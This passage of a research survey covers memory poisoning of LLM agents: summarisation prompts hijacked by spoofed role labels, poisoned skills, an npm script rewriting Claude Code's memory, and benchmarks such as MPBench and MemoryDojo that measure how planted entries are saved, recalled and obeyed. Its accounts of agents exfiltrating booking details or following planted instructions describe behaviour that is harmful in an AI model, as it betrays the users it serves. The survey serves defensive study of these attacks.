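3. When the session ended, the software put the whole conversation, including the page, into the summarising prompt. The hidden text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from the prompt's own instructions. The model took part of the page for instructions and copied the attacker's aims into the summary.
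4. Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. Bedrock loaded the summary, and the assistant made the booking correctly while also sending the details to the attacker's server.

The standard summarising prompt required the model to keep every detail of the conversation but not to identify where each one came from, which makes it the weak compaction prompt that Dash and colleagues describe. But the attack also relied on the model confusing data with instructions, which they link only to explicit commands in their list. The summarising step is a request to a model, so it is open to prompt injection like any other request.

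Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, so the poisoned memory could affect only the person who had opened the page. It also left Bedrock's optional protection, Guardrails, switched off, and reported one working example rather than a success rate. Unit 42 says the problem isn't a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon replied that Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy is an effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that this and Bedrock's standard check on user input can together stop the attack it showed. Neither company describes a change to the product, so developers who leave these protections off are still exposed.

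In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) argues that the model often gets blamed for a fault in ordinary code. He examined how nine coding agents prepare a conversation for the summarising step. Before that step, the software records who wrote each message in a separate role field (user, tool and so on). Five of the agents, including Cline, Aider and OpenHands, then turn the conversation into one plain string, with a text label marking each message. If an attacker puts an imitation of the user's label into a file or a web page, the line after it looks exactly like something the user typed once it is in the string.

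The attack can succeed even when the summarising model does its job correctly, because that job includes recording what the user has asked for. In the five agents that use plain text, the summary presented the false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of runs. The other four, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, keep the role in a separate field, and their rate was 0%. The attacker's text often survived in their summaries too, but it was attributed to a document. An LLM judged whether each summary presented the text as the user's, and a second model from another family gave the same judgement on all 18 sampled cases.

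Dabirsiaghi then tested whether agents would act on the false approval and run the attacker's command. In short conversations, they nearly always did. When the context window was full, which is when compaction normally happens, the rate fell to 20–40%, even though the false approval still reached the summary every time. In a live test of one product, pi, the agent ran the command in about half the attempts, and never in matching runs without the false line. The test agents had no sandbox and didn't ask for permission. Codex blocks network access by default, which would have stopped this command.

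This summary lasts for only one long task, so it isn't strictly persistent memory, but it loses track of who wrote what in the same way, and the same fix would apply to both. Developers can keep roles in a separate field, or alter any text that imitates a role label before they build the string. A rule in the prompt telling the model to distrust the history stopped only 13% to 25% of cases. Checking the summary against the user's real messages, which the software still has, caught 77% and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

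### Distillation of a finished task into a skill

Here the trigger is a feature of the task, such as an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a success. The agent decides whether the task deserves a skill and what the skill should contain. Dash and colleagues count a user's request for a skill as an explicit instruction, because the user made the decision.

When an agent saves the steps of a successful task as a reusable skill, it can also save a step that an attacker inserted. Suppose an agent sets up a data pipeline using a file whose instructions include a download from the attacker's server. The setup works, so the agent saves the whole sequence as a skill and repeats the download in later pipeline tasks.

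Dash and colleagues' example of this attack is almost identical to their example of a false record under a standing policy, but here the agent files the text as a skill to follow, rather than as a precedent it may or may not copy.

Some agents also revise their skills after each use. They treat a step as tested if it runs without an error, and later steps may depend on its output, so removing it would break the procedure. Dash and colleagues list this process as one of nine weaknesses, but their benchmark checks only one session after the write, so it doesn't show how a bad skill develops over many uses. Other studies have tested skill poisoning in more depth.

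### A write that bypasses the agent's judgement

Researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without using any of the four channels. In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a software project from a stranger's repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package contained an installation script, a normal feature of the package manager npm. The script overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer.

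The script ran with the user's permissions and changed the files directly, without the model deciding to save anything. It also changed a global settings file so that the attacker's text entered the context before every prompt. It then changed the command that starts Claude Code so that automatic memory would be on even if the user had turned it off. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

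Such a script could do a lot of damage without touching the memory, but changing the memory also let it influence the agent's later advice. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, where they had the same standing as the developer's instructions. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key, it recommended putting the key in a source file that others could read, and gave no warning.

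After Cisco reported this, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, starting with version 2.1.50. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority but doesn't prevent a script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the computer's user and any script they run as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position is common in software security, but it is harder to defend when the agent itself suggests the installation, as it did here.

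In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler said that one poisoned memory can reach other users and other agents. The published demonstration covers a single developer's computer, so it supports the claim that a poisoned memory can affect later sessions and projects, but not the claim that it can reach other people.

### Demonstrations and actual use

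Of these product cases, only the advertising that Microsoft documented was in actual use. Researchers staged the attacks on Gemini, Bedrock and Claude Code using their own accounts and machines. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says attackers aren't using the technique broadly yet and most examples come from researchers.

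Microsoft, however, describes the advertising as already widespread. The two statements are compatible, because companies that want to be recommended have different aims from criminals who want passwords. The advertisers also had little reason to hide, and they put plain commands into links that anyone could inspect, so Microsoft could find them by searching for words such as "remember". A criminal who planted an ordinary-looking false fact would be much harder to find this way, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

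### How often poison is saved and used

The product cases show that each attack is possible but not how often it works. Dash and colleagues measured how often such attacks work with MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases that cover email, web browsing, files, calendars, the chat service Slack, scripts and skills. An LLM generated the cases from templates. The researchers ran them on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that also creates skills. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings.

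In each case, the agent performs a task that exposes it to the poisoned text. When the session ends, an LLM judge checks the memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a question on a related subject, and the judge decides whether the agent's response reflects the poisoned text. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample of the judge's decisions by hand and report that the decisions agreed with human judgements.

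The "influence" columns below cover only cases in which the write succeeded. The "overall" columns give the product of the two published rates for each attack. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Signal | Channel | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: overall | HERMES: write | HERMES: influence | HERMES: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Strong | Explicit instruction | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
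| Conditional command | Strong | Explicit instruction | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim | Strong | Compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| False fact | Weak | Standing policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False record of a past task | Weak | Standing policy | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Poisoned skill | Weak | Skill | none | none | none | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
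| Mean | | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

On average, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw ended in influence, compared with about 43% on HERMES. OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so its mean covers only five attacks. Excluding skills from the HERMES mean gives 44%, so skills don't explain the difference. Multiplying OpenClaw's two mean rates gives 6%, slightly above the actual figure, because the direct command, which had by far the most influence on OpenClaw, had one of the lowest write rates.

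Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text, which an attacker can easily reach. The gap is largest for false facts, which HERMES saved almost eight times as often as OpenClaw.

The agents also differ in how they read their memory. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool, so a poisoned entry has no effect if the model doesn't search. This probably explains much of the difference in influence between the two agents. HERMES's approach resembles the one Anthropic dropped in Claude Code.

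Loading an entry automatically doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. On HERMES, strong-signal and weak-signal attacks were saved to memory at similar average rates, about 68% and 65%. But once saved, strong-signal poison influenced the later session in 83% of cases on average, compared with 46% for weak-signal poison. Unlike a stored command, which tells the agent what to do, a stored fact matters only if it is relevant to the question.

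OpenClaw saved conditional commands nearly four times as often as direct ones, probably because the save happens after the user replies and looks like the user's request. Rehberger exploited the same effect in Gemini. But the saved conditional commands influenced a later session in only 14% of cases, compared with 44% for direct commands, and Dash and colleagues don't say why. Overall, the two attacks were about equally effective.

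The comparison doesn't separate the two design choices, because the two products also differ in other ways. Nobody ran HERMES with automatic loading turned off, for instance. Dash and colleagues also describe a tension between useful and secure memory, since agents read and write memory freely to do better on long tasks. They measured only security, so MPBench can't show how much usefulness an agent would lose by being more careful.

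Dash and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model, and others may behave differently, and that they simulated delivery in the email, Slack and web cases. The poisoned text appeared next to the user's request in a block labelled as external data, and the agent was instructed to treat that data as untrusted. In a real deployment, the agent would fetch the text through a tool, probably without such a specific warning, so the measured rates could be too low. They could also be too high, because the agent was certain to see the poisoned text and the later question was always related to it. Yang and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind also mostly keep the memory system fixed while varying the attack.

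Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested a stronger attack on OpenClaw, sending poisoned messages through a working mail server. Each attack used only one email and counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it. The attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had optimised the emails in advance on a simulated agent, whereas MPBench fills in templates. The model and the delivery also differed, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed, but the 5% from MPBench is clearly not an upper limit for OpenClaw.

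## How a stored entry returns, persists and spreads

A stored false note affects a later task only if it survives the memory system's processing, ranks above other entries in a search, reaches the context window and changes what the model does. In the invoice example, the agent then forwards an invoice and may save a record of doing so, which becomes a second false note.

The retrieval function *R* and the write function *W* form a loop. *R* brings back entries at the start of a session, and *W* saves material from the session when it ends. If *R* returned poison and the agent acted on it, the session's record probably contains the poison too, and *W* can save it again. Yang and colleagues, who built MemoryDojo, call it persistence when the original entry comes back, and propagation when the poison comes back from an entry that the system wrote or rewrote in a later session.

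### What extraction does to an entry

In many memory systems, an LLM picks out the facts from a session that seem worth keeping and rewrites them as short entries, instead of saving the session word for word. Two unrelated papers, both called *MemPoison*, examine how this affects poisoned text. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) designed an attack that survives the extraction, and Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that compares types of memory.

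Wang and colleagues first tested older attacks on agents that each held 2,000 harmless entries, using personal, medical and financial questions. One attack, AgentPoison, attaches a false claim to a trigger phrase and is meant to surface the claim only when a later question contains that phrase. It succeeded on 43% to 72% of questions when the store kept text verbatim, but on 0% to 31% with A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, which all process text before saving it. Sometimes the model extracting the entries dropped the trigger as irrelevant. Other times it saved the trigger and the claim separately, or reworded the trigger so that it no longer matched.

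Their own attack succeeded on 77% to 95% of questions with the same three systems. It presents the trigger and the claim as one connected fact and makes the trigger look like a proper name, because LLMs tend to copy names unchanged. The connection matters most. Without it, Mem0 still stored both parts in about half the attempts, but the poison was never the top result for a later question. Extraction therefore stops crudely written poison, but an attacker who knows what extraction preserves can write poison that survives it.

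This attack works only if the trigger appears in a later question. The attacker could put the trigger in a document that the user asks the agent to read, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to type, but either is harder than sending one email and waiting.

Memory systems also merge, update and delete old entries. After 40 rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still succeeded on 92% of questions when the system merged entries, 95% when it updated them and 90% when it deleted less important ones. Merging did more damage to the ordinary memories, and the agent's accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40.

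Gao and colleagues compared stores that keep whole passages, separate facts, or hierarchical summaries of notes. Across ten models, poison changed the agent's answers most often when the store kept whole passages and least often when it kept separate facts. They think breaking a text into facts dilutes a malicious update.

### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

MemoryDojo tests the whole loop with 155 trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of tasks, and the agent starts a fresh session for each task. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Ninety-three of the trajectories stay within one of these domains and contain between 3 and 35 tasks each.

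In each run, Yang and colleagues added poison to a single tool result, normally in the first session, and then let the agent continue its ordinary tasks. The attacker's goals were easy to check, such as sending a particular email or transferring $10 to a particular account. An LLM judge searched the store and the retrieved entries for the poison. It counted rewritten and partial versions as matches, so a retrieved entry that matched didn't always contain the full instruction.

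The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with poison that the researchers had not tuned to any memory system. All rates are percentages.

| System | What it returns | Write rate | Recall rate | Influence when recalled | Influence on all later tasks | Runs with any later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Up to 5 session notes, including linked ones | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
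| Graphiti | Up to 10 facts about how things are related | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 |
| Letta | A core text shown in every session, plus search results | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | Up to 20 extracted facts | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Memora | Facts, plus the sessions they came from | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 |

A-MEM shows how the stages multiply. Out of every 1,000 later tasks, about 898 brought back some of the poison. In 23.39% of those, or about 210, the agent did what the attacker wanted:

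0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210.

That matches the 21.02% in the table, apart from rounding. The write rate isn't a further factor because the recall rate already includes runs in which the write failed.

Graphiti and Mem0 have almost the same influence, about 8%, for different reasons. Dividing the recall rate by the write rate shows roughly how often stored poison is returned, though the trajectories differ in length. The result is 34% for Graphiti and 93% for Mem0. Graphiti stores each session in full but returns only facts about relations. In one banking run, the stored session contained the exact poison, but the facts Graphiti returned left it out. Mem0 failed to save the poison in about four runs out of ten. The agent also acted on Mem0's entries less often, perhaps because extraction had weakened the instruction.

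In Letta, the poison influenced 15.30% of later tasks and 16.67% of runs, which suggests that once a run was affected, most of its later tasks were too. A-MEM had far more affected runs, but fewer affected tasks in each. The difference is probably due to Letta's core text, which the agent receives with every task. In one run with tuned poison, the false instruction entered the core text in the first session and was still at the top of the agent's memories before session 20.

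### The original entry and its copies

Yang and colleagues distinguished persistence from propagation by comparing the store before and after the poisoned session and marking the entries that had become poisoned. They treated any other poisoned entry that appeared later as a copy.

Of the sessions in which A-MEM recalled poison, 60% involved only original entries, 8% only copies, and 32% both. Across the five systems, copies appeared in 18% to 40% of such sessions, rarely without an original. When the researchers tuned the poison to each system, that range rose to 37% to 63%.

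When an agent retrieves the false instruction and sends the attacker's email, the record of that session can enter memory as another copy. The next search may find both the instruction and an example of the agent following it, which makes the instruction look like established practice. Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the agent more likely to obey, and influence did rise with the number of copies. But the tuned poison was also better written, so the results don't show how much the copies contributed.

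MemoryDojo may understate how much poisoned memories spread. It leaves retrieved memories out of each session record, so the poison spreads only if it reappears in the agent's words or actions, or in a tool result. A system that saved its entire context window could create a new copy each time it retrieved the poison, even when the agent ignored it.

### Poison tuned to the memory system

Yang and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rewrite the poison for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs in a separate environment. The next table shows the percentage of later tasks that the poison influenced in this test and in three others with GPT-5.6-Luna.

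| System | Untuned | Tuned | Tuned, added midway | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.02 | 44.01 | 31.91 | 8.24 | 4.66 |
| Graphiti | 7.76 | 9.31 | 4.52 | 2.73 | 1.54 |
| Letta | 15.30 | 46.26 | 6.65 | 14.29 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | 7.90 | 21.02 | 25.00 | 6.43 | 2.58 |
| Memora | 20.38 | 29.76 | 23.40 | 8.44 | 5.32 |

Tuning raised influence in every system, though only slightly in Graphiti. Most of the gain came after retrieval. In Letta, tuning raised recall of the poison from 65% to 72% of later tasks, but the share of those tasks in which the agent obeyed it rose from 24% to 64%. In Mem0, tuning also raised the write rate from 61% to 77%.

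A test of only the first session would have missed this. The tuned poison had less immediate effect than the untuned version in A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the poisoned session in 4% of runs, down from 23%, but the poison influenced later tasks more. The one sign a user might notice was that the agent completed fewer of its real tasks with A-MEM (61%, down from 72%) and Letta (54%, down from 69%).

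The researchers also tried the tuned texts on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. With all four models, influence was lowest for Graphiti and high for A-MEM and Memora. The model still made a large difference. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta recalled the poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them.

### Whether the later task is related

Thirty-one trajectories mix the four domains and run for up to 60 sessions, with the agent keeping one memory throughout. In these trajectories, A-MEM's poison influenced 22% of later tasks in the domain it targeted and 4% of tasks in other domains. Most of that drop occurred because the agent obeyed recalled poison less often, in 5% of cases on unrelated tasks compared with 27% on related ones. Recall fell less, from 82% of related tasks to 66% of unrelated ones. Graphiti's poison had no influence outside the domain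 it targeted.

Influence also faded with time in four of the systems. The exception was Letta, where it stayed at about 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested the effect of relevance more directly. They studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document or web page causes an assistant to save a false memory about its user. The memory stays inactive until a later conversation makes it relevant. In 500 cases they tried to change the assistant's answers, for example by planting a preference for a brand, and in another 200 they tried to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files.

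They tested two ways of writing memories. In one, the assistant's own model selects what to save. In the other, a separate program monitors the conversation and does the saving. The table gives the write rates for each, and how often the poison influenced a related later session once it was in the model's context. In each pair of percentages, the first is for answers and the second is for actions.

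| Model | Write rate, assistant's model saves | Write rate, separate program saves | Influence when recalled, related request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 80.4 / 61.5 | 42 / 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 91.5 | 75.0 / 46.5 | 54 / 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 6.5 | 13.6 / 5.5 | 69 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 67.0 | 54.2 / 59.0 | 83 / 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 81.0 | 78.8 / 65.0 | 78 / 82 |
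| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 / 88.5 | 86.4 / 82.5 | 85 / 80 |

The paper's abstract reports write rates of 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2.6. These rates are for false memories that are meant to change answers and that the assistant's own model saves. Write rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when it used instructions and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

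For the later sessions, Pulipaka and colleagues put successfully injected memories in a store with harmless ones, so that a model with few successful writes could still be tested fairly. A separate model then selected which memories to show the assistant. It selected the poisoned memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it did so 3% to 8% of the time for memories about answers and 13% to 18% for memories about actions. Once a poisoned memory was in context, the assistant was also much less likely to use it if the request was unrelated, doing so 0% to 6% of the time for memories about answers and 6% to 17% for memories about actions.

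Across the whole chain from document to later behaviour on related requests, the attack changed answers in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases and actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. The 3.0% figure is probably for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saved very few of the false memories about actions. Once such a memory was in its context, the model still acted on it in 60% of related tasks, so it was protected mainly because it rarely saved them.

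The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that real products are vulnerable, but they don't give a general success rate because the cases came from attacks that had already worked.

In MemoryDojo, agents obeyed untuned poison in only 14% to 24% of the tasks in which they recalled it, compared with 60% to 89% in the sleeper tests for actions. A likely reason is that in the sleeper tests, Pulipaka and colleagues chose a request on the same subject as the poison, while MemoryDojo's agents moved on to their next task. A user with varied work will often give the agent tasks for which the poison is irrelevant. The sleeper figures may be the better guide for someone who sends invoices every day, if the poison is about invoices.

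### Competition from earlier memories

For the last column of the MemoryDojo table, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 50 harmless conversations, containing roughly 500 messages, before the mixed-domain tasks began, and influence fell in every system.

The write rates hardly changed, so the memories were about as easy to poison, but recall fell from 70% to 38% for A-MEM and from 74% to 44% for Memora. When either system recalled the poison, the agent followed it about as often as before. Memora's poison influenced only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task.

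With Letta, recall fell from 56% to 8%, and in none of the 124 runs did the agent carry out the attacker's aim in a later session. Yang and colleagues think the earlier conversations affected what Letta promoted to its core text. Letta's influence also fell from 46% to 7% in the test where poison was added midway, which fits this explanation. Zero successes in 124 runs makes a high success rate very unlikely, but a rate of 1% or 2% could easily have gone undetected.

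MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, makes an agent answer a question about one thing, such as a patient, with data about another. Its success rate averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% on a shopping task with GPT-4o. The conditions favoured the attacker because the shared memory started almost empty and the agents stored each record whole. In the hospital tests, the attacker sent 15 queries for each target while other users sent 50, so poisoned records made up at least a fifth of the store.

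Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-record agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers first added six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%, respectively.

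GPT-4o-mini resisted the attack at the injection stage, where the success rate fell from 100% to 27%. With Llama, the injection success rate stayed at almost 100%, but the agent then followed the correct examples instead of the poisoned ones. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

The test covered only one pair of patients, one question and 50 versions of the attack. The agent also found records by counting how many characters differ between two queries, which favours any record that names the same patient. A search by meaning might have produced a different result.

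Even so, the six records that Sunil and colleagues added weakened the attack more than Dong and colleagues' 100 harmless queries did on two of their three datasets. Two of the six records related to the victim, while none of the 100 queries did. Correct entries on the same subject as the poison probably protect better than many unrelated ones, though the two studies also differed in their models, search method and number of attack queries.

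Wang and colleagues tested MINJA in a much fuller store and normally allowed the attacker one entry. With 2,000 harmless entries and no extraction, the attack succeeded on 6% to 45% of questions. With extraction, it succeeded on 1% to 26%, because the memory system discarded parts of the reasoning or split it up.

In a test of their own attack, researchers raised the number of harmless entries from 1,000 to 7,000, and a single poisoned entry still came first in more than 95% of searches that contained the trigger. The trigger makes the question resemble the poisoned entry more than any other entry in the store, so adding ordinary entries doesn't lower the poisoned entry's ranking.

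### Poison in several pieces, or waiting for an occasion

An attacker can also divide a false claim among several entries. The attacker might write in one note that a company has two servers for releasing software, in another that the new server is faster, and in a third give the new server's address, which belongs to the attacker. Each note looks harmless, and they mislead the agent only when it reads them together.

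Gao and colleagues' benchmark of 1,227 cases includes divided entries, single false entries and entries that take effect only on a particular occasion, such as the preparation of a month-end report. With no defence, single entries changed the agent's behaviour in 45% of cases, divided entries in 52% and entries tied to an occasion in 77%.

To find out whether the entries really caused the bad answers, the researchers removed the poison from the retrieved material and ran the same request again. Between 89% and 96% of the bad answers then became good ones. For divided poison, they also measured whether the pieces depended on each other. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the change in the answer when piece *i* is missing, and Δ*ᵢⱼ* the change when both *i* and *j* are missing. The interaction is

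Ω = Δ*ᵢ* + Δ*ⱼ* − Δ*ᵢⱼ*.

Suppose the attack needs both pieces. Removing either one or both stops it completely, so each of the three changes is 1, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the two pieces acted independently, Ω would be 0. The measured average was 0.18, so the pieces did depend on each other, though far less than in this extreme example.

Dividing the poison makes the attack harder to complete, because the search has to return all the pieces at once. In tests with filters on what the agent could save, 39% of the divided attacks got into the store but never came back complete. When the search did return all the pieces, 84% of the attacks worked.

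### Designs that raise or lower exposure

Poison affects the most sessions when it is in text that an agent sees in every session. This happened with Letta's core text once it was poisoned, and HERMES, which also loads its memory automatically, was the more exposed of the two agents in MPBench. Letta's results also show that exposure depends on timing, because a new user's core text is nearly empty and therefore easy to take over. Stricter rules for core text would make sense, especially in the first sessions.

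Exposure also depends on how much of the original session a system returns. A-MEM and Memora return long stretches of it, and untuned poison influenced them most. Memora can also retrieve a harmless fact, follow its link to the original session, and return poison that the search had not found. Graphiti returns short facts and was the least exposed overall.

Returning less doesn't seem to have made the agent worse at its work. In the runs with untuned poison, the agent completed 80% of its tasks with Graphiti, more than with any other system. When the researchers asked about the earlier conversations, though, the agent answered 70% of the questions correctly with Graphiti, compared with 77% with A-MEM and 75% with Memora. With Mem0, which keeps only extracted facts, it answered 64% correctly.

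The evidence is mixed on whether the agent's own model or a separate program should decide what to save. When Wang and colleagues attacked HERMES through its chat window, the agent's own model did the saving. Claude Opus 4.6 stored the poison in 20% of attempts, while GPT-4o and three other models stored it every time. When a separate memory system did the saving for Claude Opus 4.6, it stored the poison in 92% of attempts, which favours leaving the decision to a cautious model. But in the sleeper tests, every model's memory took in the poison less often when a separate program did the saving. Neither arrangement is safer in general, because the chat attack stated a false preference openly and the sleeper attack hid it in a document.

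When an agent uses a single memory for every kind of work, poison from one domain can affect tasks in another. Separate memories for domains such as banking and travel would have prevented this cross-domain damage in MemoryDojo, but most of the damage was to tasks in the same domain as the poison. Separation would also prevent the agent from sharing useful facts between domains.

An agent that saves records of its own actions can turn one false instruction into several entries. It could omit actions prompted by retrieved memories, but it would first have to know which memory led to which action.

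These comparisons all involve complete products, which differ in several ways at once. Nobody has yet run Letta without its core text, for example, or Graphiti with full sessions in its results, so the ranking of the systems is better established than the reasons for it.

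## Lessons and skills distilled from past tasks

Many newer agents save what they learned about how to do a task, as well as facts and records. A stored lesson can affect more of an agent's work than a stored fact can. For example, a method for searching one online shop may also work on others. The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* distinguishes insights (single rules or tips) from workflows (sequences of steps). Workflows are much like skills, which Dash and colleagues treat as a separate channel into memory.

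### From a finished task to a stored lesson

*Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns workflows while it uses websites. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If it judges the task a success, the agent's model extracts routines likely to recur, and the software adds them to memory. Each workflow describes its goal and lists a series of steps, and each step records what the page shows, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so an order for dry cat food becomes a general routine for finding a product. The agent also builds new workflows on old ones. On a map site, it learned to find a place by name, then reused those steps in a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

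The researchers tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites. With GPT-4, it completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best published agent that had no human-written guidance. An agent given 14 expert-written workflows completed 33.0%.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store short lessons instead of full workflows, and they learn from failures as well as successes. Their system repeats the same cycle for every task:

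1. The software finds the most similar past task and puts the lessons from it into the system prompt.
2. The agent attempts the new task.
3. An LLM judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer.
4. The LLM writes up to three lessons about why the attempt worked or what to avoid next time. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
5. The software adds the lessons to the store without merging or deleting any.

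Ouyang and colleagues compared their system with their own version of AWM on 684 WebArena tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also helped fix software bugs. On SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4% of the bugs with it and 54.0% without it. AWM did much worse in these tests than in the original ones, and with Claude it made the agent slightly worse, so the benefit of stored workflows seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

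### How a stranger's claim becomes the agent's own conclusion

Both systems discard details on purpose, because a lesson tied to one website is of little use elsewhere. Doing so also discards the record of where the lesson came from. Suppose a user asks an agent with a memory like ReasoningBank's to total the stock in a supplier's spreadsheet, and a stranger has claimed in a comment in the file that repeated rows are export errors.

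1. The agent opens the file. The software still labels the comment as tool output.
2. The agent believes the comment and writes in its reasoning that it will delete the repeated rows because they are export errors. The claim is now in the agent's own words.
3. The software prepares a record of the task. ReasoningBank uses the agent's reasoning in place of the full text of what it read, which would be too long, so the comment itself may already be missing.
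4. The judge sees a finished total and marks the task as a success.
5. The LLM writes a lesson that recommends deleting repeated rows before totalling a table. ReasoningBank's instructions forbid any mention of specific websites, queries or strings, so the lesson leaves out the supplier and the comment.
6. When a similar task comes up, the software puts the lesson into the system prompt and introduces it as something the agent learned from past interaction.

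This fault occurs even when every step works as designed, unlike the compaction fault that Dabirsiaghi traced to ordinary code. ReasoningBank keeps the record of the original task next to the lessons, so an investigator could trace a bad lesson back to that task. But the agent that uses the lesson receives only its title and content.

The judge is a weak safeguard. On WebArena's shopping tasks, it correctly judged whether the agent had succeeded 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy and found little difference in how many tasks the agent completed, but the simulated errors were random. An attacker would try to cause errors that all favour the same bad lesson.

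### False records of success

An attacker can also plant a ready-made record of a success that never happened. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tried this on DataInterpreter, the MetaGPT framework's data-analysis agent, with GPT-4o as the model. The agent looks up similar past successes to use as examples. The attacker supplies a document containing code, such as a project's README file. When the agent runs the code, the code creates a store of false records that later sessions use.

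The store held 110 records. One hundred gave ordinary advice, which made the store look normal, and ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed. The attacker had labelled these ten as safe and validated. For each query, the agent combined the three best matches by wording with the three best by meaning. Over 12 queries about common data tasks, 23 of the 48 records it retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. Combining two searches helped the attacker, because a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one of them.

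This measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He say the agent adopted the shortcuts, but their figures don't show how often. The attacker's document also supplied all 110 records, including the harmless ones, so the poisoned records weren't tested alongside an agent's real history. Several of the queries covered the same subjects as the poisoned records. An agent that runs code from a stranger's README also has a more basic security problem, as Cisco's attack on Claude Code showed.

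Srivastava and He proposed a defence based on digital signatures but did not test it. The agent would sign a record only after it had completed the task and the environment had confirmed the result, and would later ignore any record without a valid signature. This should stop a script from planting records, as long as the script can't use the signing key. It wouldn't stop a bad lesson that the agent itself drew from a real task, because the agent would sign that too.

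### Correct lessons applied too widely

The comment in the supplier's spreadsheet may be true, in which case deleting repeated rows would give the right total for that file. But in a list of payments, two identical rows may be two real payments. A stored lesson is too general if it leads the agent to use a method in any situation where the method doesn't work.

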